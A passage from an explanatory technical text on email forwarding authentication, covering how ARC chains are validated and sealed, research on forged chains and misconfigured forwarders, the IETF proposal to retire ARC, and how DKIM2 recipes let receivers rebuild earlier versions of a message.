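- `pass`: there was a chain, and it was valid.
- `fail`: there was a chain, and it was not valid.

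### Validation and sealing at one hop

A sealer validates the existing chain when the message comes in and adds its own set when the message goes out. Validation takes seven steps, in which N is the highest instance number on the message:

1. Collect the ARC sets. If there are none, the status is "none". If there are more than 50, it is "fail".
2. If the newest seal has `cv=fail`, the status is "fail".
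3. Check the structure. Each set must have exactly one of each field, and the numbers must run from 1 to N without gaps or repeats. The first seal must have `cv=none` and every later one `cv=pass`.
4. Check message signature N against the text that arrived. If it does not verify, the status is "fail".
5. Optionally, check the older message signatures from N−1 downwards and stop at the first that fails. The lowest number that still verified is the "oldest-pass" value, or 0 if they all did. A failure here does not affect the status.
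6. Check every seal, from N down to 1. If any does not verify, the status is "fail".
7. Otherwise the status is "pass".

The server also runs SPF, DKIM and DMARC in the usual way. It then makes its edits, and only after the last of them does it seal the message:

1. If the newest seal already had `cv=fail` on arrival, add nothing.
2. Otherwise take the next instance number.
3. Copy the results from arrival into ARC-Authentication-Results.
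4. Sign the message as it now stands, in ARC-Message-Signature.
5. Put the status from validation into the `cv` tag of ARC-Seal, and sign all the ARC fields.

The order of validating, editing and sealing a message matters. *Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft of the standard, reports that many early implementations failed because they validated and sealed in a single pass, which left no room for an edit in between.

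R, M and S stand for the results, message signature and seal fields of a set. A star marks a seal whose signature value is still empty, as it must be while the sealer computes the signature.

```
seal 1  =  Sign(key of sealer 1,  R1, M1, S1*)
seal 2  =  Sign(key of sealer 2,  R1, M1, S1, R2, M2, S2*)
```

The second seal covers the whole first set, including the first seal. If someone later changes the first sealer's results, both seals fail, and repairing them would take both private keys. The message signatures do not protect the results, because they leave out all ARC fields. Andersen and colleagues still listed as an open question whether the seal would prove useful in practice beyond what the message signature offers.

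Once a chain fails validation, no later server may continue it or start a new one, even if the cause was a temporary DNS fault at one hop. The server that discovers the failure adds a set with `cv=fail`, and its seal covers only that set, because the fields of a malformed chain may have no definite order. The receiver must then treat the message as if it had no chain.

### Alice's message through two intermediaries

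Suppose again that Bob subscribed with an alumni address, `bob@alumni.example`, which forwards to `bob@mail.example`. This time the alumni server keeps the club's address in MAIL FROM but adds the line "Forwarded by the alumni office" to the end of each message. Both the club and the alumni office use ARC.

The club's server finds no chain on Alice's message and sees all three ordinary checks pass. It adds the tag and the footer, then seals. The edited message fails DMARC at the alumni server, just as it did when the club sent it straight to Bob's server, but the ARC chain is valid. The alumni server decides to accept the message anyway, adds its line and seals in turn. Bob's server receives these fields, with the newest at the top and some routine tags left out:

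```
ARC-Seal: i=2; cv=pass; d=alumni.example; b=<seal 2>
ARC-Message-Signature: i=2; d=alumni.example;
    h=from:to:subject:date:dkim-signature;
    bh=<hash of body with footer and alumni line>;
    b=<message signature 2>
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=2; alumni.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bounces@club.example;
    dkim=fail header.d=bank.example;
    dmarc=fail header.from=bank.example; arc=pass

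ARC-Seal: i=1; cv=none; d=club.example; b=<seal 1>
ARC-Message-Signature: i=1; d=club.example;
    h=from:to:subject:date:dkim-signature;
    bh=<hash of body with footer>;
    b=<message signature 1>
ARC-Authentication-Results: i=1; club.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=alice@bank.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=bank.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=bank.example

DKIM-Signature: (the bank's, as before)
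From: Alice <alice@bank.example>
Subject: [club] Thursday's meeting
```

All three ordinary checks fail, as they would without ARC, and the bank's policy asks for rejection. Bob's server then turns to the chain:

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Structure | two complete sets, numbered 1 and 2, with `cv=none` and then `cv=pass` |
| Message signature 2 | verifies |
| Message signature 1 (optional) | fails, because the alumni line changed the body |
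| Seal 2 | verifies |
| Seal 1 | verifies |
| Chain status | pass, with an oldest-pass value of 2 |

This takes at most four DNS key lookups, two for each set. Bob's server can now read the club's report, in the first set, that Alice's message passed DMARC for `bank.example` when it reached the club.

### Why older message signatures may fail

Message signature 1 matches the text that left the club, but Bob's server never receives that text because the alumni office adds a line. If the chain were valid only when every message signature verified, that line would break it, and ARC could handle only one intermediary that edits the message. In their 2018 draft, Andersen and colleagues describe each message signature as "designed to be brittle". It lasts only until the next change to the message, while the seals last for the whole journey. They compare the system to the handling of legal evidence,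 where each custodian notes the condition of the sealed bag that arrives, puts the evidence into a new bag and signs the custody form.

The seals can last because they cover only ARC fields, which an honest intermediary has no reason to edit.

The alumni server had to check message signature 1, which was the newest when the message arrived, and its `cv=pass` records that the check succeeded. Each message signature therefore gets one compulsory check, by the next participant in the chain. If that participant then edits the message, everyone further along has to trust its reported result. The first set still contains the club's body hash, and the DKIM signature still contains the bank's, but Bob's server can't recover the earlier texts from these hashes. DKIM2 addresses this by recording the changes themselves.

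Seal 1 therefore proves nothing about the text Bob reads. If the alumni server had changed "3 pm" to "4 pm", or replaced Alice's words with a request for money, it would have computed message signature 2 from the new text, so that signature would verify. Both seals would verify too, because the ARC fields in the first set would be unchanged. Message signature 1 would fail, as it does when the server adds a harmless line. A dishonest server could also take the club's set from an old message and attach it to a new one. In all these cases Bob's server would compute the same status and the same oldest-pass value, so it must rely on the alumni office's word that the club's results apply to the text Bob received.

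If the alumni server had forwarded the message unchanged, message signature 1 would still verify at Bob's server and the oldest-pass value would be 0. The club's signature would show that the club had sent this text, and seal 1 would tie that signature to the club's results. Bob's server would have to trust the club but not the alumni office. The fifth validation step is optional, but a receiver that skips it can't tell these two cases apart.

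In the edited case, Bob's server has to trust both the alumni office and the club. The alumni office could have attached the club's results to the wrong text, and the club could have reported a check that it never made. In *Revisiting Email Forwarding Security under the Authenticated Received Chain Protocol*, Wang and Wang (2022) identify this trust as an important assumption behind ARC, which relies on forwarders being trusted and following the protocol. They also suggest that a receiver can use the message signatures to analyse changes along the chain, but the signatures only help to show where the text changed.

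### What a valid chain asserts and omits

A valid chain shows that certain domains sealed the message, in a certain order, and reported certain results. Andersen and colleagues set out what it is evidence of at each instance number:

1. The sealing domain sent out the message with this body.
2. It determined the recorded results when it received the message.
3. The earlier part of the chain was on the message at that point, with the status given in `cv`.

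Bob's server can confirm the first point itself for the latest sealer by checking the message signature. For the other two points, it has only the sealers' statements. Andersen and colleagues call a recorded result "more akin to testimony" than to hard evidence, because nobody else can repeat the original check. The signatures establish who recorded the result and that nobody has altered it since. The standard states that the accuracy of the results does not affect the chain's validity.

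The research agent in the purchasing example could likewise check the supplier's signature and sign a note saying that it was valid. If the second firm's agent passed that note on with its condensed version of the price list, the purchasing agent would know who had checked the signature, but it would still have to trust the second firm that the condensed version matched the original.

Each row of the next table shows Alice's two-hop example with one change. Unless otherwise noted, the club checks the message honestly and seals it.

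| What happens | Chain status at Bob's server | Oldest-pass |
|---|---|---|
| The alumni server changes nothing and seals | pass | 0 |
| The alumni server adds its line and seals | pass | 2 |
| The alumni server changes "3 pm" to "4 pm" and seals | pass | 2 |
| The club reports `dmarc=pass` without checking, and the alumni server changes nothing and seals | pass | 0 |
| The alumni server changes nothing and does not use ARC | pass, with only the club's set | 0 |
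| The alumni server adds its line and does not use ARC | fail | none |
| The alumni server alters the club's results and seals | fail | none |

ARC doesn't record what changed, so the harmless line and the false time produce identical results. As Adams and Levine describe it, the intermediary can indicate that some transformation happened, but not which one. Bob's server can narrow down where the message changed. The club reported a valid signature from the bank, and that signature now fails, so someone changed the message after it reached the club. The oldest-pass value of 2 means the message changed between the club's sealing and the alumni office's. But the server can't tell whether either change was benign, because it has neither earlier version to compare.

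ARC also does not record intermediaries that do not take part. If the alumni server forwards the message unchanged without sealing it, the chain contains only the club's set and is still valid, and Jones and Andersen count it as intact. If a server edits the message without sealing it, the chain breaks, but nothing in the message shows which server broke it or whether the edit was malicious.

A later server could also remove participants from the record. It could delete the alumni office's ARC set, rewrite the message and seal it as the second intermediary. Google warns Workspace mail users that ARC does not stop forwarders from removing ARC fields or adding harmful content. Jones and Andersen accept that ARC can't prevent this, but point out that the culprit has to sign with its own domain, which gives receivers someone to hold responsible. This is a fair answer, but a weak one if the domain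 is newly registered and has no reputation to lose.

Finally, like a DKIM signature, the chain does not cover the envelope addresses, so anyone with a copy of a sealed message can replay it unchanged to recipients none of the sealers intended.

### The receiver decides whom to trust

Andersen and colleagues write that "ARC is not a trust framework". A receiver that checks DMARC may accept the results in a chain "as a matter of local policy", but need not. A valid chain does not oblige the receiver to deliver the message, and the standard recommends treating every sealer with suspicion.

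Jones and Andersen describe three receivers that would all be following the rules. The first overrides a `p=reject` policy whenever the chain is intact and the first sealer reported a DKIM pass matching the From address. The second does so only for a limited number of sealers, and the third ignores ARC. The first receiver's approach is unsafe on its own because any later sealer can attach the first sealer's results to different text. The same guidance also describes an override that depends on every participant in the chain having a good reputation, which fits the mechanism much better.

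Microsoft 365 administrators can make this choice by hand. Microsoft's *Configure trusted ARC sealers* tells them to enter the domain that appears in the `d` tag of the sealer's fields. Microsoft's servers then use the results recorded by that sealer when they authenticate a message. If the servers override a DMARC failure because of those results, they add `compauth=pass reason=130` to the header, so the administrator can see why the message got through.

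If Bob's server trusts both `club.example` and `alumni.example`, it can deliver Alice's message despite the bank's request to reject it. It should still scan the content, since even a trusted sealer may have missed something harmful or be under an attacker's control. It can also report the override to the bank in its next DMARC report, with the chain status, the domain and selector of each seal, and the IP address that first delivered the message to the club. The club and the alumni office may also send reports, so the bank can receive several about one message.

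If Bob's server has never dealt with the alumni office, verifying every signature in the chain isn't enough to decide whether to deliver the message, because ARC identifies the office but doesn't show whether it is honest.

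## Why a valid chain did not make forwarded mail trustworthy

Alice's message fails DMARC at Bob's server, but it carries a valid ARC chain from the club and the alumni office. That suggests a simple argument for delivering it:

1. The chain is valid, so nobody has altered the sealers' records.
2. The first record reports that the message passed DMARC for `bank.example`.
3. So the message came from the bank, and Bob's server can accept it.

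The third step follows from the first two only if every sealer, up to the last one that changed the text, was honest and did its checks correctly. Bob's server has to find that out some other way, for example from the mail the club and the alumni office have sent it in the past.

Longer chains make this condition harder to meet. Suppose that five sealers each edit a message, and that each is reliable 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five were reliable is:

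```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95  =  0.95^5  ≈  0.77
```

Nearly one chain in four would contain a record that Bob's server shouldn't have relied on. For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each sealer would have to be about 99% reliable.

The 95% is invented, and the calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. A careless sealer may still pass on a genuine message. If the last two sealers change nothing, the third sealer's message signature still verifies, so Bob's server has to trust only the first three, and the figure rises to 86%. But such averages are little help against an attacker, who can choose the route, and anyone can register a domain, publish a key and run a sealer that always makes false claims.

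### A forged chain at four providers

In 2021 Wang and Wang tested whether large mail providers relied on ARC chains from unknown forwarders. They posed as a forwarder and sent messages in the name of three real domains, one for each DMARC policy, to their own accounts at Gmail, Outlook, Fastmail and Zoho. There was no original message or sender. In half the tests they added a single ARC set, signed with their own key, which falsely reported that the message had passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They kept the text harmless so that spam filters would not affect the outcome.

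All four providers correctly found that the messages failed DMARC. They then handled them as follows:

| Receiver | Policy `none` | Policy `quarantine` | Policy `reject` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, with or without the forged set | spam folder | spam folder, with a warning | blocked |
| Outlook, with or without the forged set | spam folder | spam folder | spam folder |
| Fastmail, with or without the forged set | inbox | spam folder | spam folder |
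| Zoho, without the forged set | inbox, with a warning if SPF failed | blocked | blocked |
| Zoho, with the forged set | inbox, no warning | inbox, no warning | blocked |

The forged ARC set changed the outcome only at Zoho. Under `quarantine`, Zoho blocked the message without the forged set but delivered it to the inbox as ordinary mail with it. Under `reject`, Zoho seems, from the error codes, to have refused the message before checking ARC.

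Zoho's software checked the chain correctly, and the chain was valid. Wang and Wang conclude that Zoho misunderstood what a valid chain means. Zoho had acted on the faulty argument described above. Wang and Wang were still reporting the problem to the company when their paper appeared.

Gmail's result is less impressive than it looks, because a receiver that ignored ARC completely would have had the same result. But Liu and colleagues found that Gmail did use ARC results from a few sealers it trusted. Together, the two studies suggest that Gmail chose which sealers to trust, as the ARC standard intends.

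### Honest sealers with faulty software

A sealer can also mislead a receiver by mistake. In *Weak Links in Authentication Chains*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested 30 email services and argued that a message is only as trustworthy as the weakest party that checks it. Only three of the services used ARC (Gmail, Office 365 and Zoho), and two of them implemented it incorrectly.

When Gmail forwarded a forged message to a Zoho account, Zoho wrongly recorded a DMARC pass in its own ARC results and dropped the warning it normally showed when a message's sender addresses did not match. Office 365 wrote incorrect SPF, DKIM and DMARC results into the ARC sets it added. Microsoft had not intended to deceive anyone, but a later server would have found the seal on those results valid and would have had no way to tell that they were wrong.

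Wang and Wang confirmed in their own tests that both companies had corrected these faults by October 2021. The forged-chain problem at Zoho was new.

Wang and Wang found other weaknesses in ARC software. OpenARC, an open-source program for mail servers, produced signatures that were broken or did not match the message, and its developers had not actively maintained it since 2018. The ARC standard recommends that when a service seals a message, its own message signature should cover the sender's DKIM signature. Zoho, Outlook, Fastmail and the widely used mailing-list program Mailman 3 left the DKIM signature out, so ARC did not protect it from later changes. Of the services that Wang and Wang tested for this, only Gmail included it.

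Forwarders made a similar mistake with ordinary DKIM signatures. Shen and colleagues found that Alibaba Cloud, Office 365 and Yahoo signed forwarded mail without checking that it was genuine. If a forger used an address at the forwarder's own domain, the forwarder's signature was aligned with that address, and the forgery passed DMARC from then on. Alibaba pointed out that the DKIM standard suggests signing forwarded mail, but it acknowledged the risk and promised to deal with it. Yahoo confirmed the flaw but did not consider it urgent. Shen and colleagues wanted the standard to specify when a forwarder should sign, and in particular to rule out signing mail that had never passed a DKIM check.

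### Careless forwarders and other people's users

Authenticating a message sent directly depends on the settings of two parties, and forwarding adds a third. Liu and colleagues found that the party with the weakest settings commonly determines whether a message appears authentic, though its own users may suffer no harm.

Ten of the 16 email providers studied let a user forward mail to any address without its owner's consent. All 16 also let users exempt at least some senders from DMARC, so mail from those senders got through even if it failed the check. Together, these settings could put other people at risk, though each seems to endanger only the user who chooses it. An attacker could use an account with both settings to forward forged mail to a stranger from the servers of a well-known company.

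The consequences were serious because many organisations share those servers and list them in their SPF records. Outlook stopped its customers from writing mail in one another's names but did not apply the same control to mail they forwarded, so a forgery in another customer's name could pass DMARC even when the receiver's server ran its checks correctly. Over 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains were exposed to this weakness at Outlook or one of five other providers, as were 32% of US `.gov` domains, including the State Department's.

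ARC made one such attack possible. Fastmail forwarded forged messages for users who had exempted the supposed sender, and added an ARC set to each message. Zoho accepted Fastmail's ARC results but misread them because of the fault that Shen and colleagues had found, so it delivered the messages to the inbox. Any of Zoho's more than 10 million users could have received one. The attack needed both Fastmail's lax setting and Zoho's bug. For domains with a `reject` policy, Fastmail could have prevented it by refusing the forged mail.

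Some providers assumed that mail forwarded by a large company was safe. Gmail accepted messages from Outlook that failed DMARC if the domain in the From field had a policy of `none` or `quarantine`. Outlook made a similar exception for nine major providers when the policy was `none`. Gmail and Outlook thus treated a forwarder's reputation as evidence about each message it forwarded, although anyone could open an account with the forwarder.

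Wang and Wang saw the same effect with Apple's Hide My Email and Firefox Relay, two services that hide a user's real address behind an alias. Both replaced the From address with one of their own, so the forwarded message passed DMARC for the relay's domain. Gmail blocked forged messages or sent them to the spam folder when they arrived directly, but delivered them to the inbox when either service forwarded them. Apple refused messages that forged the domain whose DMARC policy was `reject`. Firefox Relay forwarded everything and deleted all earlier authentication fields, including any ARC sets, so Gmail could not check the original sender.

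Criminals were already using some of these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues began their study partly because someone had sent phishing messages through mailing lists at their own university. They reported all their findings to the companies concerned, and by 2023 the position was as follows:

| Service | Response |
|---|---|
| Gmail | fixed the reported problems |
| Zoho | fixed its ARC fault and was strengthening its ARC software further |
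| Hushmail | stopped forwarding mail that fails DMARC |
| iCloud | did the same, except for domains with the policy `none` |
| Microsoft | began rejecting forged mail from domains with the policy `reject`, a partial fix |
| Freemail | stopped forwarding forged mail in the names of its customers' domains |
| Gaggle | promised to start enforcing DMARC |
| Mail2World | added spam filters but remained vulnerable |
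| Runbox | did not regard the problems as vulnerabilities |

Runbox thought it enough to investigate an account after someone complained. That policy puts little burden on Runbox, since the complaints would come from people at other providers. The victims can't change a forwarder's settings, and the forwarder has little reason to change them for the victims. In *Scammers Can Abuse Security Flaws in Email Forwarding to Impersonate High-profile Domains*, UC San Diego's account of the study, first author Alex Liu said that a full repair would mean rebuilding systems that had accumulated over four decades.

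### Allow lists instead of reputation

To use ARC safely with unfamiliar sealers, a receiver would need a reputation system, a regularly updated record of how each sealer behaves. Mail providers already kept such records for sending domains and IP addresses, but a server that rarely sends spam may still report the results of its authentication checks incorrectly. Adams and Levine describe a reputation system for sealers as a second trust infrastructure that receivers would have had to run alongside the one they already had.

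Receivers generally didn't build a reputation system for sealers. According to Adams and Levine, even the early adopters relied on allow lists, which are fixed lists of sealers whose results they always or mostly accept. Liu and colleagues could infer some of these lists from their test accounts. Gmail accepted results from itself, Fastmail and Pobox, a forwarding service. Fastmail accepted results from those three and Zoho. If a message sealed by Zoho then failed DMARC, Zoho's results could therefore count at Fastmail but not at Gmail.

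Allow lists were manageable partly because so few organisations sealed mail. Wang and Wang looked for ARC in 674,564 message headers from a disposable-email service, which is not a representative sample of the world's mail:

| | November 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Message headers | 407,357 | 267,207 |
| Sending or forwarding domains | 10,740 | 11,277 |
| Messages with DKIM | 88.5% | 88.7% |
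| Messages with ARC | 23.2% | 13.4% |

The 23.2% is a misleading measure of how widely ARC had spread. In the 2020 data, only six providers had added ARC sets, and all but 53 of the 94,633 sealed messages used Microsoft's key. Many of those seals may have been of little use. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Outlook sealed only messages that would pass DMARC after forwarding anyway, and receivers don't need ARC for those.

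An allow list of six entries is easy to maintain. If ARC had spread to the forwarders it was meant for, such as university alumni offices and small clubs, each receiver would have had to decide whether to trust thousands of them.

Wang and Wang also questioned whether ARC adds much for sealers that are on the list. If a receiver already trusts a forwarder, it can accept that forwarder's mail without ARC. If it doesn't, it shouldn't start trusting the forwarder because of a valid chain. They expected this to narrow ARC's uses and slow its adoption.

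Levine answered this in an April 2022 post to a list for network operators. An honest mailing list may still be bad at stopping spam, because it typically forwards anything with a subscriber's address in the From field. If the list seals what it forwards, the receiver can check whether each message passed authentication when it reached the list, and filter out the forgeries that the list let through. Levine called this "retroactive filtering". A sceptic who signed himself Mike (2022) asked for data and said that in his experience mailing lists had no such problem with spam.

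Levine's argument shows how ARC can help with a trusted forwarder, since a receiver can trust a club to report its checks honestly without trusting it to block every forgery. Liu and colleagues' findings support his premise. Gaggle, for instance, did not enforce DMARC, so it passed forged posts on to its subscribers. But the receiver still needs a list of forwarders it trusts, and ARC used this way does not help with a forwarder the receiver has never heard of.

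### The proposal to retire ARC

On 30 January 2026, Trent Adams of the email security company Proofpoint asked the IETF's DMARC working group to end the ARC experiment. The group adopted a draft by Adams and Levine on 22 April. If the IETF approves the draft, ARC will become "Historic", the label for standards that people should no longer adopt.

Adams and Levine accept that ARC delivered one thing its designers promised, a handling history that receivers can verify. They object that this history doesn't justify overriding a DMARC failure unless the receiver also knows the sealers' reputations. Forwarders are numerous and constantly changing, so keeping a record of each takes a lot of work. Several attempts at an internet-wide reputation system failed during ARC's ten years, and Adams and Levine know of no plan for another. Allow lists worked between particular partners but did not scale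 to the open internet, and they gave attackers a reason to break into a listed sealer or imitate one.

Receivers that did use ARC applied it in different ways. Each had to decide how many hops to accept, what to do with a broken chain, how to handle conflicting results from different sealers, and when ARC could override a DMARC failure. A club that sealed its mail correctly therefore could not predict whether the seal would help at any particular receiver.

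Adams and Levine advise against new deployments of ARC between organisations. They say receivers may keep checking existing chains to diagnose problems, but should not base delivery decisions on them without robust information about the sealers' reputations. Organisations that already use ARC should plan to switch it off or limit it to their own systems.

The draft relies on what operators have widely reported and contains no usage figures, which was the main complaint when Adams first suggested retiring ARC. Seth Blank (2026), who co-edited the ARC standard and co-chaired the working group, objected in a personal capacity that Google and Microsoft used ARC heavily and found it valuable. He thought it was a mistake to retire something "clearly in use and valuable" for lack of data, and he hoped the large providers would share theirs. He also thought ARC should be retired by the document that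 introduced a successor.

On 1 February, in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*, Blank wrote that he had become more comfortable with retiring ARC before a successor such as DKIM2 was published, after hearing from two engineers working on DKIM2 and, privately, from others. Brotman (2026), an anti-abuse engineer at Comcast, supported taking on the document straight away.

Members of the IETF working group were still debating in late July whether they had consensus to make ARC Historic. In August they began a new discussion titled "Whose reputation matters in an ARC chain?"

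### Where ARC still works

ARC has worked best between servers with established trust. Adams and Levine report that its early successes came inside single organisations and tightly controlled data centres, where a message passed through several of the operator's own machines. The operator used ARC to confirm that none of them had changed the message unexpectedly. A valid chain does not show that its sealers are trustworthy, but the operator could easily vouch for these because it controlled them all.

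Microsoft extended ARC beyond such a setting. In 2019 it used ARC only for mail between its own customers and services. Since June 2022 each customer has been able to name outside sealers that it trusts, such as a company that filters its incoming mail. Microsoft advises customers to list only legitimate services that they need and that regularly change messages in ways that make authentication fail. This is an allow list, but a sensible one, because a company that hires a mail filter has a contract with it and knows what it does to messages. Bob's server has much less information about the alumni office.

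Google still presents ARC to its business customers as a way to reduce failures for forwarded mail, but warns in its documentation that ARC provides no information about the reputation of senders or forwarders.

Apple appears to have moved towards ARC. In 2021 Wang and Wang found that iCloud neither checked nor added ARC sets. Two guides for bulk senders, by Egressif and Palisade, now report that Apple requires anyone who forwards mail to iCloud addresses to add ARC headers (*Provider deliverability · iCloud Mail*). The requirement shows that Apple wants the information, but it doesn't show how much weight Apple gives it.

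These uses are compatible with most of what Adams and Levine say. Google, Microsoft and Apple handle enough mail to judge the main forwarders for themselves, and a company can vouch for its contractors. A small receiver has neither advantage when mail arrives from an unknown club. Blank's point about evidence still has some merit, because the large providers are the ones who could show how many genuine messages get through to their users because of ARC, and the case for retiring it would be stronger if it took those numbers into account.

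Levine called ARC "a reasonable remedy" in 2022, but by October 2024 he expected everyone to forget about it once DKIM2 was in use. *What do do with ARC* (2024) quotes his message, in which he also wrote that ARC's inventors were now working on DKIM2. The draft asks operators to stop deploying ARC without waiting for DKIM2. Until DKIM2 is ready, a mailing list that follows this advice will mostly have to keep replacing its authors' addresses.

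## How DKIM2 records changes so that they can be undone

ARC gave Bob's server signed reports about an earlier version of Alice's message, but not the earlier version itself. DKIM2 lets the server rebuild that version. Each system that edits a message attaches instructions for reversing the edit, and the receiver uses them to recover the text that the bank signed.

The DKIM2 standard is unfinished. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) of Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, is version 09 of the draft, dated 1 November. Recent versions have made substantive changes to the design. Version 07 removed two flags that let a sender ask intermediaries not to edit a message or send out multiple copies, and version 09 added a new kind of DNS record. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026), a companion draft from September, still includes advice for operators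 on using the two flags.

### Two new header fields

A Message-Instance field identifies one version of the message by its hashes. A DKIM2-Signature field records one hop. The bank's server adds one of each before Alice's message leaves for the club:

```
Message-Instance: m=1; h=sha256:<header hash 1>:<body hash 1>
DKIM2-Signature: i=1; m=1; t=1780304400; d=bank.example;
    mf=<alice@bank.example>; rt=<list@club.example>;
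    s=june:rsa-sha256:<signature 1>
```

The real fields encode the envelope addresses, which appear here in plain text. The tags of the signature field have these meanings:

| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `i` | the number of this signature |
| `m` | the newest version of the message when the signer signed |
| `t` | the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `d` | the signing domain |
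| `mf`, `rt` | the MAIL FROM and RCPT TO addresses of this hop |
| `s` | the selector, the algorithm and the signature itself |

The public key is stored in the same place in the DNS as an ordinary DKIM key, so the bank can keep using its existing key.

Unlike a DKIM signer, a DKIM2 signer cannot choose which header fields to sign. The header hash covers every field except those on a fixed list, mostly fields that servers add or remove in transit. Ordinary DKIM signatures and ARC fields are on that list, so a message can carry all three kinds of record without conflict. The body hash follows DKIM's "simple" form and always covers the whole body.

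The signature covers only the two new kinds of field, Message-Instance and DKIM2-Signature, written below as V and D. A star again marks a field whose signature value is still empty.

```
signature 1  =  Sign(bank's key,  V1, D1*)
signature 2  =  Sign(club's key,  V1, V2, D1, D2*)
```

The hashes inside V1 and V2 protect the text indirectly. The club's signature also covers the bank's, as each ARC seal covers the earlier seals.

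### The club's recipe

Suppose again that Bob subscribed with his alumni address. Alice's body has three lines, counting the blank one. The club adds two more as a footer and puts "[club]" in front of the subject. Its server then writes a recipe, a short list of instructions for getting back to the version that arrived:

```
{"h":{"subject":[{"d":["Thursday's meeting"]}]},
 "b":[{"c":[1,3]}]}
```

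The `h` part covers the header and the `b` part covers the body. A `d` step supplies literal text, here the old subject. A `c` step copies a range of lines from the current version, here lines 1 to 3, which leaves out the footer. Header fields that aren't in the recipe stay as they are. If the club had also added a List-Id field, the recipe would need the entry `"list-id":[]`, in which the empty list of steps means that the receiver should delete the field.

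Added text makes for a short recipe because the receiver only has to leave something out. When an intermediary deletes or replaces text, the recipe must contain what was lost. If the club changed "3 pm" to "4 pm" as well as adding its footer, the body part would have to read:

```
"b":[{"d":["The meeting has moved to 3 pm."]},{"c":[2,3]}]
```

The club encodes the recipe and puts it in a second Message-Instance field, together with the hashes of the edited message. Then it signs:

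```
Message-Instance: m=2; h=sha256:<header hash 2>:<body hash 2>;
    r=<recipe>
DKIM2-Signature: i=2; m=2; t=1780304405; d=club.example;
    mf=<bounces@club.example>; rt=<bob@alumni.example>;
    f=exploded; s=<selector, algorithm and signature 2>
```

The `m=2` in the club's signature shows that the club made the second version. A forwarder that changes nothing adds only a signature, so the signature number rises but the version number stays the same.

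The club must verify the incoming message before signing. Clayton and colleagues forbid an intermediary from signing a message that fails verification unless the intermediary has a separate arrangement with the next system.

### Bob's server works backwards

The alumni server adds its line, "Forwarded by the alumni office", with a recipe that copies body lines 1 to 5. It signs as `alumni.example` and sends the message to Bob's server, which undoes the newest change first:

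```
version 3, as received    6 body lines, "[club] Thursday's meeting"
    apply recipe 3:       copy lines 1 to 5
version 2                 5 body lines, "[club] Thursday's meeting"
    apply recipe 2:       copy lines 1 to 3, restore the subject
version 1                 3 body lines, "Thursday's meeting"
```

At each stage the server hashes the text it has and compares the result with the Message-Instance field of that number. It also checks each signature against the fields that existed when the signer made it. If everything matches, Bob's server has Alice's exact message with the bank's valid signature on it, as well as the exact text that the club and the alumni office each sent.

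The other checks concern the route:

1. The envelope addresses that the alumni server actually used must match `mf` and `rt` in the newest signature.
2. Each signing domain must match the domain in that signature's `mf`. It may be a parent of that domain.
3. Each `mf` must match the domain of a recipient in the previous signature. The bank sent the message to `list@club.example`, so the next sender must be the club.
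4. No signature may be more than 14 days old when the message arrives, or dated more than a day ahead.

In the ARC example, the alumni server kept the club's address in MAIL FROM. Under DKIM2 it has to use its own address, or the second check fails. An organisation that receives mail under one domain and forwards it under another needs an extra signature, made with the receiving domain's key, to link the two. Instead of the envelope addresses, that signature can carry an `nd` tag, which names the domain that will sign next.

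A message that passes every check is, in the draft's terms, "fully verified". The next table varies what the alumni server does with the club's copy:

| The alumni server | Result | What Bob's server learns |
|---|---|---|
| changes nothing and signs | pass | the office handled the message and left it alone |
| adds its line, with a recipe | pass | the office added that line |
| changes "3 pm" to "4 pm", with a correct recipe | pass | the office replaced "3 pm" with "4 pm" |
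| changes "3 pm" to "4 pm" and leaves this out of the recipe | fail | the rebuilt text does not match the club's hash |
| forwards the message unchanged without signing | fail | the club never addressed this copy to `bob@mail.example` |

Like ARC, DKIM2 passes both the message with the harmless line and the one with the false time, but it also identifies the exact change and the domain that made it. A pass means only that nobody made undeclared changes and that the message took a plausible route. Clayton and colleagues state that it does not indicate whether the declared changes are benign.

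The last row shows a disadvantage of DKIM2 compared with ARC, whose chain stayed valid in the same case. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025), an earlier paper on the reasons for the design, suggests that a receiver keep track of which outside addresses forward to its users and accept mail for those addresses.

### Alice can stay in the From field

DKIM2 has its own version of alignment, which requires the domain in the From address to match the domain of the first signature. If an intermediary changes the From address, the new address must match that intermediary's signature instead. Alice's address matches the bank's signature, and the club did not change it, so Bob's server can accept the edited message as one that Alice's bank originated. The club therefore doesn't need to replace Alice's address with its own for receivers that rely on DKIM2.

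Most receivers will also check DMARC for years, and the club's edited message still fails that check because the current DMARC standard does not recognise DKIM2. Herr therefore tells forwarders to keep rewriting the From address whenever the author's domain has a DMARC record, and leaves open whether DMARC will eventually accept DKIM2 results.

Recipes are useful even while lists do this. If the club replaces Alice's address with `list@club.example`, its recipe has to include the old field:

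```
"from":[{"d":["Alice <alice@bank.example>"]}]
```

Bob's server can restore Alice's address and check it against the bank's signature. Reply-To and the display name offer no such proof.

DKIM2 cannot replace DMARC entirely, because it gives a domain no way to tell receivers what to do with mail that fails. A forger can leave out all DKIM2 fields. Bob's server then gets the result "none", and without a DMARC policy it has no instructions from the bank for handling the message.

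The new DNS record in version 09 addresses a weakness that DKIM2 shares with DMARC. By default, whoever controls `events.bank.example` can sign for `alice@bank.example`, as the outside agency could under relaxed alignment. The bank can now publish a "strict" flag to forbid this. Clayton and colleagues call the permissive default unfortunate, but think a stricter one would disrupt too many existing arrangements.

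### Changes that an intermediary cannot or should not undo

Some edits do not suit a recipe. A company may hire a filtering service that removes dangerous attachments from incoming mail and redirects every link through a scanner. Gondwana and colleagues thought such changes might be impractical to describe. A recipe can also defeat the purpose of an edit. If a filter removed a virus, the recipe would deliver it anyway. Herr gives the example of a system that deletes credit card numbers. A recipe would put the numbers back into the header, where every later server could read them.

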